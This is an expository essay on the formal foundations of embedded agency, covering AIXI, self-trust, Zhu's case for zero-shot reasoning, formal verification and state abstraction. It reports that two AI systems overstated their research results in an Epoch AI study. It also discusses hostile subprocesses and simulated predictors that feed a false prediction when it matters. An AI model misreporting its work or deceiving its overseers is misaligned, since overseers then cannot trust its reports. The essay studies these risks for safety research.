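# Formal foundations for embedded agents: abstraction, bounded rationality, self-trust and counterfactuals

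## Agents outside the world and agents inside it

An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models and acts on, and is smaller than that world. Every person, robot and running computer program is an embedded agent. The standard mathematics of rational choice instead describes an agent that stands outside the problem, with a complete list of options and unlimited time to calculate. This difference is usually harmless, but it matters when an agent has to reason about its own reasoning or about a world too large to fit in its memory. No accepted theory covers those cases.

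### The standard picture

A gardener is deciding at dusk whether to cover some seedlings. Covering them takes an evening's work but keeps them safe, and the gardener rates that result at 90, whether or not there is frost. The gardener rates leaving them uncovered at 100 if the night stays mild and 60 if it freezes. These ratings are utilities. At this time of year one night in five brings frost, so the probability of frost is 0.2. The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Leaving the seedlings uncovered has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92, compared with 90 for covering them, so the gardener should leave them uncovered.

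Then the radio warns of frost. Suppose the station gives a warning before 80% of frosty nights and, by mistake, before 10% of mild ones. Bayes' rule turns the old probability into a new one:

P(frost | warning) = P(warning | frost) × P(frost) / P(warning) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 2/3

Leaving the seedlings alone now scores about 73. Covering them still scores 90, so the gardener should get up again.

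That is most of the theory, the prevailing account of how to choose means to one's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives its slogan as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". But the example assumed that somebody had already listed the actions, the possible nights and the result of every combination, and the gardener's own brain was not on the list.

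### AIXI, the limiting case

AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, replaces the two hypotheses about the night with every environment that a computer program could generate. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the simplest version into a single line. It is easier to follow as two, with e standing for what the agent receives at each step, an observation o and a reward r:

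$$W = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,e_1 \dots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$$\text{action at step } k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_k + \dots + r_m) \times W$$

In the first line, each q is a program that might be the complete rule by which the environment works. U is a universal machine, which can run any program, and it runs q on the agent's actions a. The sum keeps only the programs whose output matches the observations o and rewards r, and gives each a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits. A 10-bit program starts with a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program with about one millionth, so simpler environments count for more. A program that contradicts what AIXI has observed is dropped, which is a simple form of Bayesian updating. In the second line, the bracket adds up the rewards from now until the final step m. The maxima pick the best action at each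 step, and the sums average over the observations and rewards that might follow. This is the gardener's calculation with reward in place of utility.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*). Another agent may well do better in a single environment; for example, an agent built with the rules of chess will beat AIXI in the first game.

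AIXI cannot be run, and *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) traces this to the halting problem. No method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied how uncomputable the agent is. Some uncomputable functions are limit computable, meaning that a program can output guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, although nobody can tell when they have settled. AIXI with an infinite future is not even limit computable. One obstacle is that it would have to detect exact ties between actions; another is that the original definition of long-run value considers only futures in which the agent survives forever. A version that defines value differently and accepts any action within a small margin of the best is limit computable. Cruder approximations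 do run, and Hutter reports one that learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker without knowing the rules.

The same uncomputability keeps AIXI from representing its own hardware. AIXI considers only computable hypotheses, and a world containing a machine that really ran AIXI would not be computable, so none of its hypotheses describes that world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) similarly concludes that when two AIXI agents meet, neither can consider the hypothesis that the other is an AIXI agent. Limiting the agent's computation doesn't obviously help. A bounded version called AIXItl considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, but it has to work through so many of them that it exceeds its own time limit, so it is not among the programs it considers either.

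Another reason is structural, since the actions in the formula enter U from outside and no program q contains the process that picks them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, where nothing in the game can overwrite the player's policy.

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that AIXI cannot directly represent a world that goes on without it, which raises the question of whether it would drop an anvil on its own head. A program that halts would represent the end of everything, not just of the agent. One reader, a practising statistician, replied that AIXI's programs model whole universes, which can include periods without the agent, and that small children avoid anvils mainly because their parents are watching. Bensinger granted that the criticism would be very wrong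 if AIXI could eventually arrive at a conception of death. Wyeth and Hutter studied a variant that predicts its own actions along with everything else, and proved that it can fail to learn even an environment that merely echoes each action back. But the proof needs a sequence of actions chosen to cause trouble, and the agent itself might never produce one. AIXI certainly has a gap in what it can represent, but the formal results don't settle how badly it would behave as a result.

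### Four ways of being inside

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to influence. Her situation differs from his in four ways, and each means that a standard assumption doesn't hold for her.

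Emmy has no fixed input and output channels. The gardener's table treats the outcome as a function of the action. For Emmy, the action she takes is one more fact about the world, and only one action ever happens, so it is unclear what "the result of the other action" refers to. If the world also contains a copy of her running the same code, her choice appears in two places. Even a system whose channels look fixed can receive input in other ways. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, recount an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary search, meant to build an oscillator, turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The search could not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the circuit features that seemed relevant.

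Being smaller than the environment undermines Bayesian updating, which starts from a list of complete descriptions of how the world might be and rules out those that don't fit the evidence. Emmy can't store even one complete description, because it would have to include a complete description of herself, which would be as big as she is. The true world is therefore not among her hypotheses, and many guarantees in learning theory require it to be (the realizability assumption). Probability theory also assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner who knows a rule knows everything that follows from it. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box with one entrance, two exits and an elaborate contraption inside. Someone could know the contraption's exact design without knowing which exit a ball will leave by.

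Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize the point about size in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Their agent is an automaton occupying a finite region of an unbounded world such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its eight neighbours. The world has more capacity than the automaton, however large the automaton is. They also prove that Alexei's picture holds if the automaton's input includes every outside cell that can affect its interior over some number of steps. The automaton is then equivalent to an ordinary agent exchanging observations and actions with a partly hidden environment. A falling anvil violates this condition because it can change the automaton's interior without passing through its input.

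Emmy can also think about and change herself. Expected utility theory takes the agent's way of reasoning as given and ranks actions in the outside world, so Alexei can treat himself as an indivisible atom. Emmy's options include rewriting the way she reasons. To judge a rewrite, she may have to assess a successor smarter than she is now. She can't do this by predicting everything the successor will do, because if she could, it would not be smarter than she is.

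Finally, she is made of the same parts as the rest of the world, so we can no longer assume that she is a single, unified maximiser. Heat or a stray voltage can alter the components that do her thinking, and those components can also work against each other. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent with a large goal creates a subprocess whose only aim is to make money, and the subprocess then proposes plans that make money but wreck the larger goal. A broad enough search for solutions might produce a subprocess like this by accident.

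These features are connected. Emmy can improve herself because she is made of parts. The world is much bigger than she is, so it can contain copies of her, which leave her without a well-defined output channel.

Demski and Garrabrant object to AIXI even as an idealisation. They accept models that need too much computation to run, since such models can still help explain things that do run. Their objection is that AIXI succeeds by being bigger than its world, so approximating it provides a method for rough Bayesian updating but none for Emmy's other problems. Wyeth and Hutter are more hopeful about repairing AIXI. They regard a modified version that can consider worlds containing agents like itself as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, though they concede that it still assumes unlimited computation.

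### Some logic

Much of the work on embedded agents borrows a small vocabulary from mathematical logic, because what an agent made of code will do is a mathematical question. One can write a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when the ball leaves by the top exit, and do the same for any claim about what a program will output.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal system | A fixed set of axioms and inference rules whose proofs a machine can check | A common rule: from "A" and "if A then B", infer "B" |
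| Proof | A finite list of sentences, each an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines | If "A" and "if A then B" are axioms, then "A", "if A then B", "B" is a proof of B |
| Peano arithmetic (PA) | The usual formal system for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on | PA proves that x + y = y + x for all x and y |
| □φ | The sentence, written inside a system, that φ has a proof in that system | □(2 + 2 = 4) is true, because PA proves 2 + 2 = 4 |
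| Consistency | The system never proves both a sentence and its negation | PA proves that 0 ≠ 1, so a proof of 0 = 1 would make it inconsistent |
| Soundness | Everything the system proves is true | PA with the extra axiom 2 + 2 = 5 is unsound |

PA deals only in numbers, but it can express □φ because a proof is a finite string of symbols, and a number can encode any such string. "φ has a proof" then means that a number with a certain checkable property exists, so □φ is a different sentence from φ. In the same notation, "PA is consistent" is written ¬□(0 = 1), where ¬ means "not".

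By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that includes PA cannot prove its own consistency. If PA is consistent, for instance, it cannot prove ¬□(0 = 1), the statement that PA does not prove 0 = 1. A stronger system can prove this statement, but it cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The theorem also shows that a consistent system can be unsound. If PA is consistent, it cannot refute □(0 = 1), so adding this false statement to PA as an axiom produces a system that is consistent but unsound. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if Emmy demands a proof before building a successor that reasons as she does, she cannot prove that the successor's reasoning is consistent. Löb's theorem, from 1955, generalizes this obstacle.

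The remaining principle is that anything follows from a false premise. In classical logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so "if 7 is even, the moon is made of cheese" is true. For the same reason, a system that proves one contradiction proves every sentence. If a gardener covers the seedlings, the statement "if I leave them uncovered, they turn to gold" is also true.

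### Where the programme came from

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, made these problems into a research programme. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", and six supporting papers on 23 December 2014. MIRI renamed the agenda "Agent Foundations" in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda on machine learning. Demski and Garrabrant then grouped the problems under the heading of embeddedness. MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page dates the first release of their work to 2018 and a substantial revision to August 2020.

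The agenda's case for doing theory first rests partly on an analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. This method was far too slow to use, but it explained what practical chess programs approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent for agents in the world. The analogy shows that an idealisation can be useful, but it is weaker evidence that the idealisation has to come first, and they acknowledge that in many fields application preceded theory. They claim only that when mistakes can kill people and a system may find strategies its programmers never imagined, good behaviour in tests is not enough without an understanding of why it should continue.

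## Getting a new plan right at the first attempt

Soares and Fallenstein wanted theory first because some mistakes can't be corrected afterwards. Alex Zhu (2018) based the whole argument of *Another take on agent foundations* on that reason. Zhu argued that MIRI's problems belong together because an agent would have to solve all of them to get a new, complicated plan right at the first attempt, and to know beforehand that the plan was right.

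### What counts as zero-shot

Zhu calls this ability zero-shot reasoning. The name comes from machine learning, where a zero-shot learner performs a task without seeing any examples of it and a one-shot learner sees one. A reader objected that "one-shot" is the natural name for success on a single try. Zhu, who had wavered between the two names, replied that the zero is the number of failed attempts, since an agent learns from each failure much as it would from an example.

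Most human engineering is few-shot. SpaceX lost its first three Falcon 1 rockets and reached orbit with the fourth, in 2008. Each loss taught the engineers something they hadn't foreseen. A zero-shot reasoner would have had to foresee all of it. Zhu had in mind something far more powerful than a team of careful engineers. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #13*, relays the example of an AI that watches Earth for one day and then builds a spacecraft that lands on Mars.

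Zero-shot reasoning has to be new and complex, and the reasoner has to have justified high confidence in the conclusion. A gambler who picks the winner on a first visit to the races doesn't meet this standard, because the pick was lucky. Nor does a clerk who adds up a column of figures correctly, because the clerk has added up many columns before.

People sometimes come close. In 2012 NASA landed the Curiosity rover on Mars by lowering it on cables from a hovering rocket stage. Nobody had landed anything that way before, and the engineers couldn't rehearse the whole sequence on Earth, where the gravity and air are different. The landing worked, but the engineers had tested the parts separately and had decades of earlier Mars landings to learn from, so only the last part of their reasoning was zero-shot.

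### Proof as the model case

Formal verification is the closest thing in ordinary engineering to zero-shot reasoning. It uses a machine-checked proof to show that a program or design meets a written specification. The proof covers every input, including those nobody thought to test.

The advantage of formal proof over testing is easiest to see where errors are rare. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gives about 1.33382, but the chip returned 1.33374 because a lookup table in its division circuit lacked some entries. By one estimate the fault affected about one random division in nine billion, so ordinary testing was unlikely to find it. The fault cost Intel $475 million, and chip makers then turned to formal proof for their arithmetic circuits. Division suits formal proof because its specification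 is a line of mathematics that everybody agrees on.

Larger programs are harder to verify. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, verified an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what all the others on a computer may do. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took around 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. The proof still relies on the unverified assumption that the compiler that turns C into machine code, the processor, some hand-written assembly code and the code that starts the machine all work correctly.

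Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, ran randomly generated C programs through eleven compilers and looked for disagreements. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler produced wrong machine code at some point, including CompCert, whose designers had proved that most of its stages preserve the meaning of a program. CompCert's errors came from outside the proof. Some were in an unverified first stage, and others arose because the formal description of one processor left out a limit on how large a number fits into a certain instruction. After the repairs, the team spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no more wrong code, which they could say of no other compiler.

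*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems that must keep several machines in agreement even when messages get lost and computers crash. It found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the unverified code connecting the proved part to the network and the disk, three in the specifications, and two in the verification tools.

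So the proofs established what they were meant to, but a proof only shows that a program meets its written specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires a list in ascending order but omits that the list must contain the original items, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. This problem is called the specification gap. Formal verification leaves far fewer places where an oversight can go unnoticed, but people still have to check those places by reading and testing.

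The gap widens when the plan concerns the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to bridge it with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which anyone can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate might put an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule harm out. For a chemical plant, the model would cover pressures and reaction rates, and the certificate might state that a control plan keeps the chance of a rupture below one in a million per year. If the model assumes that a valve always closes and the valve sticks, the certificate no longer guarantees that limit.

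Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed a programme along these lines, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million. The general proposal is still a research plan. Its weakest component is the world model, because nobody has a reliable way to check that a model of an open environment includes everything important.

A 2026 benchmark tests a small version of this problem. An agent receives a sample of an unknown material, a simulator of heat flow through it and the result of one heating experiment, and can run four more. It must estimate the sample's properties, with 95% intervals, and predict a measurement that it isn't allowed to make. The simulator may leave out some real physics, such as a glued joint or heat loss through the sides, and the agent isn't told whether it does. At their default settings, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reliably handled missing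 physics, while the Claude 5.5 models did so only at their highest reasoning settings. The best systems can therefore notice that a model is wrong, at least in a laboratory exercise where they can run more experiments, but a zero-shot planner would have to notice without running any.

### The four missing pieces

Zhu takes formal verification as a sign that zero-shot reasoning is possible and lists four things a general version would need. The Mars spacecraft illustrates all four.

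- Making and trusting abstractions. The planner can't track every atom of the craft, so it has to treat a fuel tank as a volume and a pressure. In formal verification a person supplies the simplified description and vouches for it. A zero-shot planner has to find its own and know when to rely on it.
- Bounded rationality. Many facts about the design follow from what the planner already knows, but it hasn't the time to derive them all. It needs sensible degrees of confidence in the calculations that it hasn't done.
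- Self-trust. The planner will go on thinking during the flight, or will build a better planner to do so. It has to decide now how far to rely on conclusions that nobody has reached yet.
- Logical counterfactuals. Choosing one trajectory means comparing it with the others. If the planner is a computer program, its choice is already a mathematical fact, and the planner has to ask what would follow if that fact were different.

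The list restates the embedded agent's problems as engineering requirements. Whether anyone needs to meet them depends on an argument about AI systems that improve themselves.

### Is extreme caution enough?

Zhu says there are strong incentives to build an AI that repeatedly rewrites itself into a better AI. Its goals should survive these changes, so the AI has to judge each one well. Zhu's first premise is that extreme caution is not enough. Even if the AI thinks very hard about a proposed change and makes it only when no objection turns up, careful checkers can share a blind spot.

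Suppose that a plan has 20 steps and that the checkers think each one 99.9% safe. If the steps are independent, the chance that they all go well is 0.999^20, or 98%. Now suppose the checkers have overlooked something about three of the steps, which are really only 80% safe:

$$0.999^{17} \times 0.8^{3} \approx 0.50$$

The checkers still estimate 98%. With 100 steps and the same proportion flawed, 15 of them, they would estimate 90%, while the true figure is 0.999^85 × 0.8^15, about 3%.

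Adding checkers helps only if they overlook different things. In 1954 the designers of the American hydrogen bomb tested as Castle Bravo expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, would add almost nothing to the yield. The project had many able physicists, but a second team making the same assumption would have approved the same number. Ten copies of one AI would similarly tend to overlook the same things.

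This calculation is too pessimistic if a single oversight lies behind all three weak steps, because they will then tend to fail together. In the extreme case, where they always fail together, the whole plan goes well 79% of the time rather than 50%.

The assumption that one failed step ruins everything is more doubtful. Shah argues that a change for the worse usually degrades a system's performance and seldom turns it into something competent and dangerous. On this view, Zhu's worry fits an AI that explicitly maximises a utility function, where a small error might redirect the whole system, but powerful AI probably won't look like that. Shah's example is OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks trained to play the video game Dota 2. One version had a serious bug and still learned to beat human players. In the discussion under Zhu's essay, Shah described an error of this kind, in which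 the program was penalised for reaching level 25, which is normally good. An AI could therefore make a change, look at the results and undo it if they were worse, without ever needing a proof.

Elsewhere in the same newsletter, though, Shah lists the buggy version among the facts about OpenAI Five and comments, "Not encouraging for safety." Both readings are fair, since the bug did no great harm, but programmers have little reason to look for a bug in a program that plays well despite it.

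Another participant brought up Eurisko, an early program that modified its own rules. It sometimes disabled itself by doing so, and its programmer had to notice and restart it. Shah replied that an AI could first try each change on a copy of itself, using problems where the change should help or might do damage. A person offered a tool for altering human minds would be wise to do the same, and an AI can copy itself far more easily. The other participant thought the danger lay in changes to the part of the agent that judges. An agent might expect its future self to regret a bad path and correct it, without seeing that the change also removes the regret.

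Testing could greatly improve Zhu's figures. If trials on a copy catch nine in ten harmful changes and the agent discards those, each 80% step does harm only 2% of the time. The 20-step plan then comes out well 93% of the time instead of 50%, and the 100-step plan 68% instead of 3%. This depends on the tests catching what the checkers missed, and the people or programs that wrote the tests may have overlooked the same problems.

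### How repetition changes the odds

With 1,000 steps in the same proportion and the same tests, the chance of success falls from 68% to 2%. Zhu's second premise is that self-improvement involves taking this risk repeatedly. Zhu imagines an AI that acts for a while, checks the results, revises its plan and acts again, perhaps millions or billions of times, rather than following one enormous plan. Zero-shot reasoning is supposed to ensure that no revision introduces a critical error.

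Shah asked why the chance of such an error should be so high without it. Even one in a million might be too much over a billion years, but there would be plenty of time to bring it down, say during part of the first 10,000. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. If the first revision goes wrong with probability 1% and every later one is half as risky as the one before, the total risk never exceeds 2%, however many revisions follow. So repetition is fatal only if the risk per step stops falling. Zhu's argument would need a reason why it does, such as successors inheriting the blind spots of the systems that approved them. (Rules for judging repeated self-modification by tests come up again in connection with self-trust.)

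Shah also questioned the task, arguing that nobody is trying to build an AI that will pursue human values by itself for a billion years. A more modest system would help people with their goals and keep learning from them what those goals were, so that people would correct its course. Zhu largely agreed, saying that zero-shot reasoning would probably not be very useful for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth of ability, and that relying on human input was probably fine for anything less ambitious.

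Zhu has in mind a much narrower case, an AGI that improves itself to something near the best possible design within a year, or even within hours. In that time it would do the equivalent of millions of years of human thought, too fast for people to supervise. Shah doubted that a best design exists, since a learning method that does well in one setting does worse in another, and put the chance that the first AGI would undergo such rapid self-improvement at about 0%. If this happened only after many generations of AI, people would by then have very capable AI systems to help them prepare.

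Zhu put the probability of a gradual takeoff (the transition to much more powerful AI) at about 20%, and expected work on zero-shot reasoning to be mostly unhelpful in that case, because a stable society with AGI could solve the problem at leisure. If countries managed to coordinate on AGI at all, Zhu gave them a 50% chance of coordinating around intelligence explosions, or more like 80% if takeoff was much slower. Much of Zhu's motive for starting work in 2018 was to give the problem enough standing for governments to take it seriously when the time came. Shah thought it would be surprising if formalising zero-shot reasoning were the way to persuade them.

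### Hostile parts inside a correct reasoner

Zhu worried more about "daemons", subprocesses with aims of their own, than about an agent's goals changing at random. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a money-making subprocess wrecks its parent's larger goal. A hostile subprocess could exploit otherwise harmless errors, so it would no longer be reassuring that "most bugs only degrade performance". Zhu hoped that an AI able to reason zero-shot about the correctness and security of its own code would leave such a subprocess nothing to exploit. Zhu would have felt fairly comfortable about self-improvement without a formal theory, given assurance that no such subprocess would arise and that the AI would always accept correction.

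Shah accepts that hostile subprocesses might exploit bugs but thinks that they need separate research. In the discussion Shah gave an awkward example, Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction inside AIXI. It is about as idealised as a reasoner can be, and there is a strong theorem about its accuracy. If a computable process produces the data, the total expected squared error of the method's predictions is finite, however long the data continue. But one of the programs that the method consults might simulate a world whose inhabitants work out that somebody is using their output to predict something. They could supply accurate predictions until the method gave their program a large weight, and then a false one when it mattered. The theorem limits the total error but not the harm that a single error can do, so the specification gap remains even for a reasoner with unlimited computing power.

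Zhu granted that zero-shot reasoning would not stop hostile subprocesses by itself. Zhu was thinking of an AI so large that it resembled a society, with parts that form factions and play politics. These subprocesses would come from embedded agency, and Solomonoff induction doesn't capture them. Shah objected that Zhu had assumed the problem exists without giving a mechanism for it. That criticism seems right for Zhu's case as it stood, because how a proof would prevent such politics depends on how they begin.

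### Theory before experiments

Zhu also wrote that over the past century people had made substantial progress towards formalising zero-shot reasoning. A reader thought this gave newcomers too optimistic a picture. The reader said that nobody was sure what probabilities really are, that decision theory had mostly stalled for about eight years, and that there had been no progress on a puzzle from *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*.

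That puzzle starts from the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently strong formal system, including arithmetic, can define its own truth. If a reasoner's hypotheses are all the worlds that one such system can describe, none of them contains a box that correctly answers every question about truth in that system. If a visitor arrived with what looked like such a box, the reasoner would have to assign zero probability to its being genuine, and no run of correct answers could raise that probability. A person would be sceptical but could be persuaded. Moving to a stronger system lets the reasoner describe this box, but there is then a more powerful box that it can't describe.

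Zhu replied that "substantial" had meant real and useful, not a large fraction of what is needed. Most of the examples dated from the early to mid-1900s, and at that rate the work might take at least another century.

Researchers also disagree about whether this sort of theory can make progress without experiments. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, writes that even thinking of a useful experiment is hard. Altair argues that powerful agents don't exist yet, that they would be too dangerous to build as an experiment, and that the difficulty lies in understanding information researchers already have. Altair compares the field to the theory of computation. In 1936, Turing worked out what computers can do before anyone had built a general-purpose one, and theorists later developed much of quantum computing before the hardware existed. Altair adds that physicists got nuclear reactions and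 explosions mostly right on the first try.

One reader called this a selection effect, because people remember the elegant theories that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger number that didn't. The reader added that computation may be unusually easy to describe mathematically, and that theories of agents could also be tested today, since people and current AI systems are both somewhat agent-like. Someone else answered that most experiments are discarded too, and that relativity, information theory and the Turing machine came from pure thought. The first reader replied that scientists then checked such theories against observations and repaired or dropped the ones that failed.

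The nuclear example supports Altair less than it appears to. Before Enrico Fermi's group ran the first reactor in December 1942, it had measured about thirty smaller assemblies that could not sustain a chain reaction. The plutonium bomb was fully tested in New Mexico before it was used in war. These were very good plans that worked at the first full-scale attempt, but only after many small-scale ones. Castle Bravo came later, when the field had far more experience. The nuclear example is therefore a fair precedent for theory guided by experiment, but not for Zhu's spacecraft, which is designed after one day of watching Earth.

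### What training has produced

The premise about training has aged most visibly. Developers might simply train an AI until it reasons well enough, without any theory. Zhu answers that training can produce a system that usually reasons well without giving people a definition of good reasoning, which they could use to assess conclusions they can't check directly.

Training works best where such a criterion already exists. *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* uses the term "asymmetry of verification" to describe how some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. A quick and reliable check can supply that reward automatically, so a system can practise on problems even if nobody has written down the answers.

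Mathematical proof may be the purest case. Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem with about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and the computer-checked proof shows that they can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The agents could make any number of false starts, because only the final proof had to pass the checker. So the search was trial and error on a huge scale, but the result has the kind of justified confidence that Zhu wanted. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. In mathematics that statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so the specification gap is small.

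Research has no such checker. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked AI systems to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, and they still didn't fully solve the task. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

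This is roughly what one would expect if a criterion of correctness matters as much as Zhu thought, but Epoch's test doesn't isolate the criterion. A training method can be checked by running it and measuring the result, though this is slower and more expensive than checking a proof. The systems could also learn from their experiments, so this was few-shot research. They may also simply have lacked good ideas.

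The systems' write-ups are better evidence for Zhu's premise. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both overstated their results, even though they had already run the experiments. A zero-shot reasoner would have to judge a plan before there were any results, and with well-calibrated confidence.

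## When a simpler model can stand in for a detailed one

The spacecraft planner describes a fuel tank by its volume and pressure. This is an abstraction, a smaller description of a system that still answers a chosen set of questions about it. If the planner also has the detailed description, it can test exactly whether the abstraction can replace it. Otherwise, it must justify trusting the abstraction in some other way.

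### Merging states

The simplest abstractions merge states. In each state of the detailed model, an agent takes an action, collects a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Such an abstraction is a function φ that maps these states to a smaller number of abstract states.

*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) gives the example of Upworld, a grid ten cells high and four wide. The agent can move up, left or right and earns a reward only at the top. The agent's column never matters, so the abstraction φ can map each cell to its row, which leaves 10 states instead of 40.

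Two detailed states s and t can share an abstract state without any loss if, for every action a and every abstract state B,

$$R(s,a) = R(t,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{x \in B} T(s,a,x) = \sum_{x \in B} T(t,a,x)$$

R is the reward, and T(s, a, x) is the probability that action a leads from s to x. Two cells in the same row can lead to different cells if they have the same chance of reaching each row. Li, Walsh and Littman showed in 2006 that the best plan in the abstract model is then also best in the detailed one.

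Real situations are rarely identical, so Abel and colleagues let the two sides of each equation differ by up to a small number ε. How much value the agent loses as a result depends on how far ahead it looks. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%. A reward of 1 at every step, forever, is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the maximum possible value.

Suppose a pump earns 1 for each hour it runs and nothing once it breaks, with future rewards discounted by 1% an hour. With a new seal it never breaks, and with a worn seal it has a 1% chance of breaking each hour. An abstraction with only the states "running" and "broken" merges two states whose transition probabilities differ by just 0.01. But a pump with a new seal is worth 100, and one with a worn seal is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. The discount has the same effect on the total as a 1%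 chance each hour that the rewards stop, so adding another 1% chance roughly halves it.

The standard bound on such errors is the simulation lemma. Suppose that a model's rewards are wrong by at most ε_R and that at each step it puts at most a share p of the probability on the wrong next states. Its estimate of how well a given plan will do is then wrong by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma p}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

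With γ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and correct rewards, this comes to 99, almost the whole scale. The lemma adds a fresh 1% error at every step, even when much of the probability is already in the wrong place. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, corrected for this and obtained

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

which gives 49.75. No general bound can be lower, because the pump reaches this one exactly. The bound that Abel and colleagues give for merged states is far looser. For a pump with three detailed states and ε = 0.01, it allows a loss of nearly 60,000 on a scale that stops at 100.

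A wrong estimate does harm when it changes a decision. Suppose the agent can exchange the pump for a steady income of 0.6 an hour, worth 60. If it values every running pump at 50, it will give up one with a new seal and lose 40. Valuing them all at 100 would instead lead it to keep one with a worn seal and lose 10. Lobel and Parr show that, in general, the loss from following a model's best plan is at most twice the model's error in value. Here that limit is 99.5, so it excludes almost no possible loss.

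These are worst cases, and merging often loses much less value. Abel and colleagues tested it on Taxi, a problem in which the agent delivers passengers, with a value scale of 20. They merged states in which each action had nearly the same long-run value. Allowing differences of up to about 0.02 lost no value, although the bound for this method allowed a loss of 16. Slightly coarser merging removed a distinction the agent needed to reach its goal, and performance collapsed. However, they had first solved the whole detailed problem to know which states to merge.

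### Intervening and simplifying

The exact condition for merging states is that acting and then simplifying the result must give the same answer as simplifying the state and then acting in the simpler model. Causal abstraction extends this condition to any model of cause and effect.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, call a model that obeys the rule an exact transformation of the detailed one. In the notation of Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, the rule is

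$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

L is the detailed, low-level model and H is the simpler, high-level one. An intervention i sets some variables in L to chosen values. The function τ translates the outcome into high-level terms, and ω translates the intervention. The equation has to hold for every intervention on an agreed list.

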